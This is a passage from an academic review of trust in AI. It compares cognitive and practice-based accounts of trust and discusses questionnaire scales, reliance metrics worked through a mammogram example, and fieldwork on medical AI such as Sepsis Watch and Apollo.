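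Watson, a follower of Garfinkel, insists that trust helps to constitute action and is not an outcome of it. *Dealing With Daemons* (2024), a chapter on trust in autonomous systems, summarises Garfinkel as holding that trust is a necessary condition for understanding the events of daily life. Both claims make practice depend on trust, but the practice-based account needs practice to make trust what it is. Trust could help to make double reading what it is, as flour helps to make bread, without depending on double reading for its own nature. A necessary condition need not even be a part, since oxygen is necessary for a game of chess but is not part of the game. So Garfinkel could be right that shared activities depend on trust even if trust were a set of expectations in each participant's mind.

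To close this gap, he needs his further claim that having such an expectation is the same as letting it guide one's actions. That claim is plausible for the rules of noughts and crosses, but much less so for the radiologist who follows the software's marks exactly while expecting them to be wrong.

### Ways of combining the accounts

None of the six arguments defeats the opposing account outright, and many researchers now hold some mixture of the two. The simplest mixture, which Everett and colleagues favour, treats context as a cause of attitudes. This position can accommodate any finding that rules, colleagues or institutions affect trust. It explains compelled use well, and it can explain routine if attitudes include standing dispositions. But it gives researchers little reason to study the arrangement for its own sake. If the audit matters only because of what radiologists think of it,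 a researcher might measure their opinions and never study what the audit does.

Others treat attitudes and practices as levels that shape each other. Yasseri and colleagues describe how repeated encounters with a system create expectations, how these affect whether people accept or challenge its output, and how organisations turn such patterns into roles and rules, which then affect later encounters. They call trust a relational process and want to shift attention away from individual attitudes. But they define trust as concerning expectations about a system's competence and reliability, and such expectations belong to people. So their position is perhaps best read as a cognitive definition of trust combined with a sociological theory of where trust comes from and what it does.

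Rannisto and Vainionpää connect the levels differently, describing the same trust as passing through phases. It is quiet while habits work, becomes deliberate when they break down, and becomes quiet again once people have made sense of what went wrong. This account fits the retired teacher and the mother equally well. It is harder to apply to someone who has had no chance to form a habit or settle a doubt, such as a worker whose employer changes the software every few months.

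Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, took the idea of levels furthest by proposing to calculate a system's trust from its parts. A researcher would list everyone who deals with the AI, measure trust in each interaction at a given time, combine the results, for instance as a weighted mean, and then combine the figures for different times. With two interactions, the total at one time would be

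T = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the measured levels of trust and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose that in one clinic the radiologist's trust in the software is 90 out of 100 and a patient's trust in the radiologist and software together is 50. In another clinic both figures are 70. With equal weights, each clinic scores 70, although only the first has a worried patient. The total is thus less informative than the parts, and Benk and colleagues do suggest using the parts to find interactions where trust is low. They also admit that nobody has a settled way to measure trust when three parties are involved, as when a patient and an orthopaedist discuss a fracture that an AI has detected. Their suggestion is to split the encounter into pairs, such as the clinician and the AI, or the patient and the clinician-with-AI. A sum of this kind makes trust a feature of the whole system,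 but it builds that feature out of measurements of the separate relations. A strict practice theorist would say that it leaves out what the people do together.

The same paper proposes that researchers stop defining and measuring trust in AI and instead study narrower things that help people work with it. One of these is "critiquing", in which a user challenges an output and gets a response. A patient might dispute a predicted wrist fracture because he has no pain or swelling, and the clinician might point to the image and explain why such a small break can occur without either. Researchers could count the exchanges, time them, and record how the patient's confidence changed.

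This is one way of using different concepts for different questions. Everett and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which researchers keep the word "trust" but specify whether they mean an assessment of a system, a willingness to rely on it or actual behaviour. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* likewise separates trust between two persons from trust as a necessary condition for cooperation. Much of the disagreement between Watson and the psychologists disappears once one allows that they are studying different things, but researchers still need to study how those things are connected. A hospital that introduces a second reader, for example, will want to know whether this makes the first reader less careful, which is a question about how a practice affects a state of mind. Even the proposal to give up measuring trust still involves measuring a patient's confidence, which is a state of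 mind.

The last position is that trust is a moral relationship. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* describes it as accepted vulnerability within a relationship that carries obligations of honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. People who use an AI system have such relationships, often without knowing it, with those who built, bought and regulate it. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, and calls for developers to work with communities over long periods, both before and after introducing a system. It also argues that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may have good reason to distrust an AI system even if it meets every formal standard.

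The ethnomethodological tradition also has a moral side. *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967* (Turowetz and Rawls, 2021) traces Garfinkel's idea that people can make sense of one another only under what he called "Trust Conditions", which include a minimum of equality and reciprocity. On this reading, a practice that denies some participants an equal part is defective as a practice, even if it runs smoothly.

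A moral account combines the two sides more fully than the others do, because it covers both what the woman expects of the screening service and whether the service treats her as it should. It also explains why she might have a complaint if nobody told her that software decides how many people read her mammogram, even if the reading was correct. But it is easy to confuse what a trusting relationship ought to be with what trust is. Doctors who ignore their patients' questions are failing them, but it would be odd to deny that some of those patients still trust their doctors.

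### Two observations that would tell them apart

If the two accounts differ in more than wording, people who hold them should expect different things in some cases. The clearest case is when an experienced user moves to a new site and her opinions stay the same.

Suppose two radiologists use the same software at the same clinic. One follows 80 per cent of its marks and the other 50 per cent. Both move to a clinic with similar patients and the same software, but where a panel reviews all recalls every week instead of a second reader checking each examination. Readers there follow about 40 per cent of the marks. Before and after the move, researchers ask the two radiologists how accurate they think the software is, how much protection they think the checks give, and what they stand to lose by a mistake. Their answers don't change, which rules out perceived risk and a new attitude towards the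 arrangement as easy explanations for any change in how often they follow the marks.

If attitudes explain reliance, the two radiologists should go on following about 80 and 50 per cent of the marks. If the shared way of working explains it, both should end up near 40 per cent. If practices and attitudes both contribute, the radiologists might settle at 65 and 35 per cent, each 15 percentage points lower than before the move but still 30 points apart. The researchers would need to wait some months before counting, because people who carry on as before out of habit would make attitudes look more important than they are.

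Strictly, this would test what explains reliance. A defender of the cognitive account could still say that the first radiologist trusted the software after the move, but that her trust no longer affected how she used it. But there would be little reason to measure an attitude that had no such effect.

In the other observation, opinions change but the practice stays the same. Suppose a journal reports that the software misses more cancers in dense breast tissue than anyone had thought. Half the clinic's readers happen to see the article and rate the software lower than before. A month later, someone raises the article at a staff meeting, but no rule changes. Researchers record how long each reader spends on unmarked images of dense tissue.

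The cognitive account predicts that the readers who saw the article will start spending longer on these images at once, while the others will carry on as before until the meeting changes their minds too. The practice-based account predicts little change in either group until the meeting, when the doubt becomes something colleagues can expect one another to act on. The most informative readers would be any who leave the meeting still rating the software as highly as before. On the cognitive account, they have no reason to look longer at unmarked images unless they fear criticism for missing a cancer. The practice-based account predicts that they will look longer because this is now how a competent reader at the clinic reads.

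## Measuring trust with questionnaires and experiments

To find out whether a radiologist's opinion of the software explains how often she follows its marks, researchers need to measure her opinion and her behaviour separately. Psychologists usually measure opinion with a questionnaire and behaviour with an experiment in which people can accept or reject an AI's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. They add that a study that records only reliance has not really measured trust, which follows if trust is an attitude.

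### Twelve statements about a system

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the most used questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauruses and earlier questionnaires. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which words had to do with trust and described trust in their own words, which left a list of 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Thirty more judged how similar the words were in all 435 pairs of the 30 words with the strongest ratings. The researchers then grouped the words that people had found similar and wrote 12 statements to represent the groups. They published the scale in a journal in 2000, and later researchers usually cite that version.

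Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity". The last statement, "I am familiar with the system", measures trust less well than some of the others. A radiologist who has worked for years with software she knows to be poor could give it a 7, which would raise her trust score.

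There are two ways of scoring the answers. Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 1 becomes a 7 and a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into a single trust score. If D is the sum of the five distrust ratings and T the sum of the seven trust ratings, the score is

(40 − D + T)/12.

Other researchers average the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately and report two scores. A single score can hide large differences between users. Suppose a radiologist who has just started using the software, and has hardly any opinion of it, gives low ratings throughout, averaging 2 for distrust and 3 for trust. Her colleague, who knows that it is excellent on calcifications and poor on soft tissue, averages 4.8 and 5. Both would get 4.25 as a single score.

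### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and her co-authors recommended treating trust and distrust as opposites because the words one group of participants rated as close to trust in machines were the ones another group rated as far from distrust. The correlation across words was −0.95, where −1 would be perfect opposition. This means that "reliability", for example, suggests trust about as strongly as it counts against distrust. But nobody in the study rated a particular system, so the correlation doesn't show whether someone who trusts a system can also distrust it. Jian and her co-authors wanted later experiments to test the scale on people using automation that got worse.

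Later researchers have mostly found that trust and distrust are two quantities, where Jian and colleagues saw one. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate trust, reports that Spain and colleagues found two as early as 2008, for automation. Scharowski and colleagues then tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI did well in one and failed in the other. In the failures, the chatbot claimed, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, or the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video. On average, those who saw the chatbot do well gave it 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while those who saw it fail gave it 2.00 and 4.81, so the scale responds to how well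 a system performs.

Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis to find how few underlying quantities could account for the way answers to different statements rose and fell together. A model with one quantity fitted badly, with a fit index of 0.887 when the researchers wanted at least 0.95. Adding a second quantity greatly improved the fit, raising the index to 0.952, but the model still fell short on another of their criteria.

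The correlation between the trust and distrust scores was −0.70, which probably overstates how closely opposed they are because it pools answers about good and bad systems. A failing chatbot lowers nearly everyone's trust and raises nearly everyone's distrust, so differences between the videos produce part of the correlation. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that the correlation averaged about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

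The wording of the statements could also explain the second quantity. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements positive, and people sometimes misread negative statements or hurry past them. Their answers could therefore fall into two groups even if they had only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that trust and distrust also correlated differently with feelings. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive feelings, and distrust only −0.17. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, these figures should have been about the same size. But wording might explain this difference too, since the positive statements correlated more strongly with positive feelings and the negative statements with negative ones. Wording some of the distrust statements positively would be a better test.

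*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found the same two groups of answers when people rated written scenarios, and also left open whether the wording had caused them. The researchers kept the single score because the answers to all 12 statements were closely related, but Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using a single score. Reporting two scores seems better whatever caused the two groups, because readers can calculate a single score from two but not the reverse.

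Researchers also disagree about how many parts trust has. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a scale with four: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people weigh perceived risk against their trust, so a total score that included it would mix two things the model keeps separate. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared Jian's scale with one that follows Lee and See's framework and concluded that they measure different things. Two studies that both report "trust" can therefore disagree only because they used different questionnaires.

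### Deciding twice

The standard experiment on reliance comes from research on how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the setup: a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. When the advisor is an AI, the participant first looks at a case, such as an X-ray, and records a decision. She then sees the AI's advice and decides again. The researchers know the right answer and can arrange for some of the advice to be wrong. Because they have her first decision, they can tell whether she had already made a mistake or made it by following the AI.

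The simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*:

final decisions that match the advice / all decisions.

This is high for anyone who would have agreed with the AI anyway. The *switch fraction* counts only the cases in which advice could have made a difference:

decisions changed to match the advice / first decisions that differed from the advice.

When participants give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move. This is the *weight of advice*:

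(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20 per cent, the software's estimate is 60 and she moves to 30, the weight of advice is her 10-point shift divided by the 40-point gap between the first two estimates, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the gap is then zero.

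None of these measures depends on whether the advice was any good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores that do. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong moves to correct advice:

wrong first decisions changed to match correct advice / wrong first decisions that met correct advice.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share in which a person who was right resists wrong advice:

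right first decisions kept against wrong advice / right first decisions that met wrong advice.

### One hundred mammograms

Suppose two radiologists, Anna and Ben, read the same 100 mammograms in an experiment and decide whether to recall each woman. Their first decisions are identical, and right in 70 cases. The software assisting them is right in 80. Both radiologists reconsider a decision only when its answer differs from theirs, which happens in 30 cases.

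| First decision | Advice | Cases | Anna switches | Ben switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | – | – |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | – | – |

Each of them switches 15 times and ends up agreeing with the software in 70 + 15 = 85 cases. In a yes-or-no decision, a person can only switch to the advice or keep their first answer, so the weight of advice in each contradicted case is 1 or 0, and its average equals the switch fraction.

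| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 85/100 = 85% | 85/100 = 85% |
| Switch fraction | 15/30 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Average weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9/10 = 90% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Final decisions that are right | 60 + 14 + 9 = 83 | 60 + 8 + 3 = 71 |

Anna and Ben rely on the software equally, whether reliance is measured by agreement, switching or weight of advice. But Anna's final decisions are more accurate than the software's, while Ben gets one more decision right than he did unaided and would have done much better by letting the software decide everything.

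Both of Schemmer's scores are needed to see this. Someone who always followed the software would score 100 per cent for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and someone who tossed a coin at each disagreement would score about 50 on each. Neither is telling good advice from bad, and in both cases the scores add up to 100. Anna's scores add up to 160 and Ben's to only 70, so Ben would have done better by tossing a coin. A change in the system can also raise one score while lowering the other, as happened in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) when explanations included examples.

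Many studies use an older pair of measures, over-reliance (how often people accept wrong advice) and under-reliance (how often they reject correct advice). By this standard, Anna over-relies in 11 of the 20 cases in which the software is wrong, or 55 per cent, but in ten of those 11 she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Only one of her errors fits the definition of automation bias, compared with seven of Ben's. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes the same problem with counting how often people follow correct advice, since they may have recognised that the advice was good or may already have reached the same answer.

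Schemmer's scores are also incomplete, because they leave out the 70 cases in which the person and the software agree from the start. If the software's agreement made Ben more confident in a mistake he would otherwise have caught on a second look, neither score would change.

### What the studies measure

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance, and narrowed 729 results to 22 studies. Sixteen of these reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance, so at least one study reported the first without the second. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Some studies also asked participants for their opinions. Eight asked how confident participants were in their decisions, five used a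 trust-in-automation questionnaire, and four used another rating of perceived trust.

These counts describe a small and rather careful part of the field, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the studies they included, they found no consensus on which measures to use. They also note that nearly all such research assumes a single right answer. When a radiologist edits an AI-drafted letter to a patient, several versions may be acceptable, so researchers can't count how often she switched to the correct one.

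The newest experiments tend to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0 per cent of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7 per cent when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An overall agreement rate would not have shown how often participants followed incorrect advice.

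### Do ratings predict what people do?

Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers cannot tell from measures of trust whether people rely on AI appropriately. Anna and Ben might both give the software a 5 for trust even if they believe different marks, because the rating covers the whole system. A rating might still predict how much people rely on a system overall.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, trust scores seemed to predict people's intentions to use AI very well. Researchers showed 270 people a scenario involving a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app, and showed another 270 a similar set. Trust scores, together with background information and whether the system had done well or badly, accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variance in intentions. But participants rated their trust and then, in the same sitting, rated their intentions through statements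 such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". People who like to be consistent would give similar answers to both. The researchers also say that intentions are a limited guide to behaviour.

The link is weaker when researchers record what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked participants how far they relied on an AI and also recorded how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so people's ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variance in their behaviour. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, found a correlation of 0.37 between trust and reliance on health advice. Both correlations are respectable for a questionnaire and are evidence that attitudes matter, but most of the variation comes from other things, such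 as how hard the cases are, how confident people are in themselves, and chance.

### What control makes possible

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers decide who sees what. In a clinic, the radiologists who follow the software most may also be the busiest or the least experienced. Randomly assigning people to conditions evens out such differences. If people assigned to read about a capable medical app trust it much more than those assigned to read about an incapable one, the app's described performance is almost certainly the cause. Researchers can also make users comparable by giving them all the same cases and the same mistakes, and can include far more wrong advice than a good system would produce in a month.

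Trust is harder to control because experimenters cannot set it directly. They can make the system more accurate, which may raise trust, but this may also change reliance in other ways, for instance by making the task easier. In the scenario study with the medical app, performance no longer predicted intentions once the analysis included trust scores. This result would be expected if performance affects intentions through trust, but also if the trust and intention statements partly measured the same thing.

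Studies that share a questionnaire are also harder to compare than they appear. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of established scales, often by replacing "the system" with the name of whatever is being studied. They made such a change themselves but then checked how the altered scale performed, which most researchers do not do.

### What the laboratory leaves out

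Participants usually encounter the AI only briefly. Scharowski's participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, hardly long enough for Lee and See's loop to operate. This is a weakness of particular studies more than of the method, since Muir and Moray's operators rated their trust repeatedly while running their simulated plant. Shorter questionnaires make repeated ratings easier. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a version with three statements (the AI is reliable, I am confident in it, I can trust it), which gave much the same results as the full 12-statement version. However, Raees and Papangelis found that few studies follow reliance over time.

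Participants also have little to lose. Lee and See define trust as requiring uncertainty and vulnerability, but people who watched the good chatbot rated the risk in the scene at only 8 out of 100, so their answers may have been about quality rather than trust. Those who watched the failing car rated the risk at 89, but the danger was to the pedestrian in the video, not to them. Researchers can raise the stakes somewhat by paying for correct answers. They cannot raise them to the level of a missed cancer, because causing mistakes would mean giving deliberately wrong advice about real patients, which no ethics committee would allow.

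Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. That may not matter much for a chatbot sold to the public, but it matters more for software that only radiologists use, since a novice has few grounds for overruling it. Researchers can recruit experienced readers instead, as the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier did, but such readers are scarce and expensive. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, which lets researchers choose its errors but may teach them little about how people would treat the errors that real systems make.

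A more basic limitation is that the usual experiment pairs one user with one system. All participants see the same screen and get the same instructions, and none has colleagues or anyone to answer to. Differences in how people are organised therefore cannot explain differences between participants, and attitudes are among the few explanations left. A correlation between trust and reliance in such a study may be real, but it does not show how much a second reader or a yearly audit would matter.

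Experimenters can answer this by varying the arrangement. They could ask half of the participants to justify their decisions to a colleague, or let some consult another person. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that have improved appropriate reliance. Such experiments can show that an arrangement affects what people do, but experimenters can less easily reproduce one that staff have worked in for years and know how to adapt.

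Finally, a questionnaire may create the opinion it records. If someone asked the retired teacher in the Finnish study whether her bank's AI "has integrity", she would probably circle a number, even if she had no view before reading the question. A questionnaire can also bias the answer. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that Jian's original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* warns that interrupting people to rate 12 statements may affect how they then deal with the AI.

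The best evidence that people don't invent their trust ratings when asked is that the ratings predict behaviour to some extent, which invented ones should not. This evidence counts only if people give the ratings before they act. Someone who has just followed an AI's advice 17 times out of 20 may conclude that she must trust it, and rate it accordingly. But asking beforehand may change what people do. Researchers could test for this by giving the questionnaire to only half of the participants and comparing how the two halves behave. That would not show what the people who were not asked had thought of the system, or whether they had any opinion of it.

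## Studying trust by fieldwork

Ethnographers can also study trust by observing what people do and say at work, without asking anyone to rate it. If the practice-based account is right, trust should be visible there.

### What a fieldworker writes down

*Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) follows a Danish hospital's preparations for Apollo between 2019 and 2024. Apollo is a commercial program that analyses brain scans while the patient is still in the scanner and points out findings that may be urgent. Nielsen spent about 13 hours in meetings between the hospital and the company, and about 45 hours watching staff in the neurology and radiology departments. She wrote notes on the spot and expanded them straight afterwards. The researchers also drew on six half-hour interviews, three workshops and more than 30 documents, such as pilot plans and legal papers. They then searched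 all this material for episodes in which Apollo made people negotiate, adjust or run into trouble, and compared how different groups of staff dealt with them.

Many ethnographers explain what they observe using their own concepts. Nielsen and colleagues, for example, use "anticipatory infrastructuring" to mean the work of fitting a system into a workplace before anyone uses it routinely. Ethnomethodologists, who follow Garfinkel, instead describe how the people they observe show one another what is going on.

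Suppose an ethnomethodologist is sitting behind two radiologists. One switches on the software's marks, says "It's found the scar again", and switches them off. Her colleague says "mm" without looking up, and she returns the patient to routine screening. An interviewer might later ask her how much she trusts the software, but the ethnomethodologist asks how the remark worked. By saying "again", she presents the mark as a familiar mistake that needs no investigation, and her colleague accepts this by carrying on with his own work. If he had asked which scar, she would have had to show him.

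Nobody in this scene mentions trust, so the evidence for it has to come from what people do. People seldom comment on what they take for granted while it holds, but they ask for an explanation when it fails, as Garfinkel's players did when an opponent moved their mark. A fieldworker therefore notes what staff check and what they let pass, whom they ask for reasons, and which answers satisfy them. If the radiologists accept low scores without comment every day, but stop work and ring the supplier on a morning when every examination gets the same score, their reaction shows that they were relying on the scores to differ between examinations.

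An interview also produces what Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield call a situated account, which the radiologist fits to a stranger who wants to hear about trust. Her answer may be true, but perhaps nobody at work has ever asked her the question, and she may leave out things she would never think of telling anyone, such as what her colleague's "mm" meant.

### Before anyone uses the system

Some of the best-known fieldwork on trust in medical AI concerns Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs within hours, and no single test confirms it. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish (2018) describes the program's development at Duke University Hospital in the United States. She did about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation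 in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit.

The project's leaders believed that staff would use the tool only if they trusted it, and that trust would depend on much more than the tool's accuracy. From the start, they met managers, physicians, nurses and the hospital's IT department. They took care not to seem to tell others how to do their jobs, and explained how the tool fitted existing care guidelines. They learned that statistics persuaded managers, while front-line clinicians wanted to hear about particular cases. Several doctors advised against saying "AI" or "machine learning" to other doctors and preferred "predictive analytics". One physician thought some distrust of a new technology was right until someone had validated it, at least "when you're in charge of a life".

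The clinicians also worried about alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because a system alerts them too often. Nurses had dismissed 63.4 per cent of the alerts from an earlier warning system at Duke. A doctor explained to Elish that someone has to choose the level of risk that triggers an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. A low threshold might catch 45 of them but also flag 190 patients without sepsis, making 81 per cent of its alerts false. A high threshold might catch 30 and flag 40 patients without sepsis, so only 57 per cent of its alerts would be false, but it would miss 20 sepsis patients instead of 5. Nurses would probably come to think less of the low-threshold alerts, although the same model produces both sets.

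A dismissal rate also doesn't show why nurses dismiss alerts. A nurse may dismiss an alert because she distrusts the system, because she is already treating the patient, or because three other patients need her. Fieldwork has an advantage over computer records here, because an observer standing next to her can often tell which reason applies.

But Elish did her research while the team was still developing the tool and planning its introduction, so she could show what people did to earn trust but not whether they got it. Her findings support only the influence claim, that practices affect how much people trust, and this claim is consistent with the cognitive account. The leaders seem to have thought of trust as something each nurse or physician would come to have, and they held meetings to build it.

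Nielsen and colleagues also studied a system before routine use, but their findings raise a harder problem for the cognitive account. When the Danish discussions began in 2019, nobody had decided what Apollo was for. It might have told staff which scans to look at first, checked image quality, changed the scanning protocol, or just given a quicker overview. A radiographer who rated her trust in Apollo at that point would have been rating a system that had no settled purpose. The participants gradually agreed that Apollo would help staff decide what to look at first but would have no authority over diagnosis. They also had to work out how its results would arrive in time, where the results would appear among staff's existing screens, and who should notice and respond to them.

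So these negotiations partly determined what staff were being asked to trust. This goes beyond the influence claim, because the negotiations did more than change people's opinion of a finished product. It still doesn't show that trust is a practice. Once Apollo had a definite role, a radiographer could form an attitude towards it in that role, and researchers could ask her about that attitude in a questionnaire if they knew enough to describe the role correctly.

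Nielsen worked in project management for the company behind Apollo between 2020 and 2023. The job gave her access to meetings that an outsider might never have seen, but it may have affected what clinicians said in front of her. It also gave her some reason to see their objections as steps towards using the product. She compared what she observed with interviews and documents to guard against bias, but the company's plans are not a very independent check on an employee's observations.

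### Agreeing on what counts as accurate

In Lee and See's model, trust depends partly on information about how well a system performs. Winter and Carusi (2022), in *If You’re Going to Trust the Machine*, study where that information comes from by interviewing researchers who were developing three AI tools for the early diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. They argue that validation starts when clinicians and computer scientists choose which patient records to use, and continues while they build the software and train the model. Developers usually present it as a final test that compares the AI's answers with a standard such as expert diagnoses. At each stage, the clinicians and computer scientists negotiate the labels and criteria that will later be used to judge the AI's accuracy.

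A dispute about a different system shows why the labels matter. The developers of CheXNeXt, a program that reads chest X-rays, claimed that it outperformed the average radiologist. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, investigated the claim with the developers' help. She concluded that the images were mislabelled, and that the labels did not reflect clinical practice in any case. A program can match such labels very closely and still be of little use to patients. Sepsis Watch faced a similar problem. According to later research by Elish and Watkins, which Winter and Carusi cite, the accepted definitions of sepsis worked badly for predicting risk in real time, so the people involved had to negotiate and refine the criteria.

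Winter and Carusi say that clinicians who help to choose and refine the criteria can question the results, while one who was not involved may read the same results differently and trust them blindly. This is a useful correction to the idea of calibration. A radiologist whose confidence matches her software's published accuracy is well calibrated only if the published figure measures something that matters in her clinic.

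The study gives less support to the view that trust itself is collective. Winter and Carusi distinguish the trust experts acquire in one another from the trust they acquire by helping to develop a tool, and an individual can acquire either as an attitude. The researchers interviewed the tools' developers, so they couldn't compare insiders with clinicians who had played no part. Insiders may trust a tool because they know how its labels were produced, but also because they have spent years on it and want it to succeed.

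### Once the system is in use

Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, studied the introduction of an AI tool into daily work, although only as part of a trial. The tool checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer and moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue. Between September 2022 and January 2024, the researchers visited five departments, none of which had used an AI tool before. They conducted 11 interviews with staff before the tool arrived and 23 afterwards.

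Staff mostly saw the tool as a second pair of eyes. They did not want it to report X-rays by itself, partly because it marked too many normal features as abnormal. Whether they accepted it depended on how well it fitted their existing way of working. They thought the tool reordered the queue effectively, but how useful they found this depended on the local workload. This last finding is the most relevant to the dispute about trust, since two radiologists could agree exactly about how accurate the tool was and one would still value it more if her department had a backlog.

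Radiotherapy staff have given similar answers about a different kind of tool. Before a patient has radiation treatment, someone must outline the organs that the beam should avoid, and software can now draw the first version. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* uses 32 interviews to examine how staff have found working with this software. According to King's College London's summary, *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026), staff were overwhelmingly positive about software that took over routine drafting and left judgement, correction and accountability to them. This enthusiasm is hard to describe as simply high or low trust, because someone who corrects every outline can be glad of the software without believing that its outlines are right.

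Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lebovitz and others, which found that diagnostic radiologists developed ways of questioning an AI system's result and relating it to their own judgement, rather than simply trusting or rejecting the system. Some were better able to do this than others.

*No longer morally justifiable*, an ethnography of a Scandinavian hospital, suggests a different reason why people use AI. Staff had come to see waiting times as unacceptable and AI as the only way to shorten them. They adopted riskier practices with AI because good care now meant not keeping patients waiting. A visitor who saw them work quickly with the AI and rarely stop to discuss it might easily have concluded that they trusted it.

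### Asking people what trust is

Watching people use an AI system reveals little about those who are affected by it but never use it, such as a loan applicant or a patient whose doctor consults an AI. Passi and Jackson had already studied how AI practitioners establish trust among themselves when they work with data. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead asked seven practitioners and seven "decision subjects", people affected by decisions that others make with AI, what they understood by trust in AI and what influenced it.

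Like Lee and See, the interviewees said that trust involves vulnerability and positive expectations. They added that the task must be complex enough for the question of trust to arise. The practitioners distinguished trust from trustworthiness, reliance and compliance. Both groups' answers suggested that other people affect trust in AI more than the system's features do. Transparency and knowledge of AI mattered in different ways to different groups.

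Interviews are a good way to draw out such distinctions. If a practitioner says he complies with a system he doesn't trust, that is useful evidence, because compliance and trust might look the same to an observer. But the researchers had asked the interviewees to define trust, so they unsurprisingly gave definitions. Two of the practitioners worked on explainable AI and another had a background in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines and systems, so some of them may have already known the standard definition.

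The finding that other people affect trust more than the system's features do is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on what 14 people think causes trust. A developer who says what makes doctors trust an AI is reporting his own theory about doctors. The researchers also recruited participants partly through colleagues and friends. The finding is a good reason to test the influence of other people in an experiment or watch for it in a workplace, but it does not show how strong that influence is.

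Researchers' findings also depend on the concept of trust they start with. *Beyond the algorithm*, a study of AI in radiology and oncology, uses sociological theories of trust as relational and institutional to interpret what its participants said. *From resistance to reliance*, about radiologists, starts from trust as a psychological state. Suppose a radiologist told both teams that she trusts the software because the hospital's physicist tests it every week. The first team could record this as trust in a relationship between colleagues, and the second as a reason for her attitude to the software. Doing fieldwork does not determine which concept researchers use. *Adoption of medical artificial intelligence*, Rey and Bouaynaya's ethnographic study of hospital practitioners, is framed in terms of cognitive and emotional trust.

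### When a smooth routine is trust

The most serious objection to identifying trust by observation is that an analyst may call any smooth routine trust, as the Scandinavian hospital illustrates. People also work smoothly out of habit or fear, or because they have no time to do anything else. If all these cases count as trust, a fieldworker who reports that the staff on a ward trust their software has said only that their work is going smoothly.

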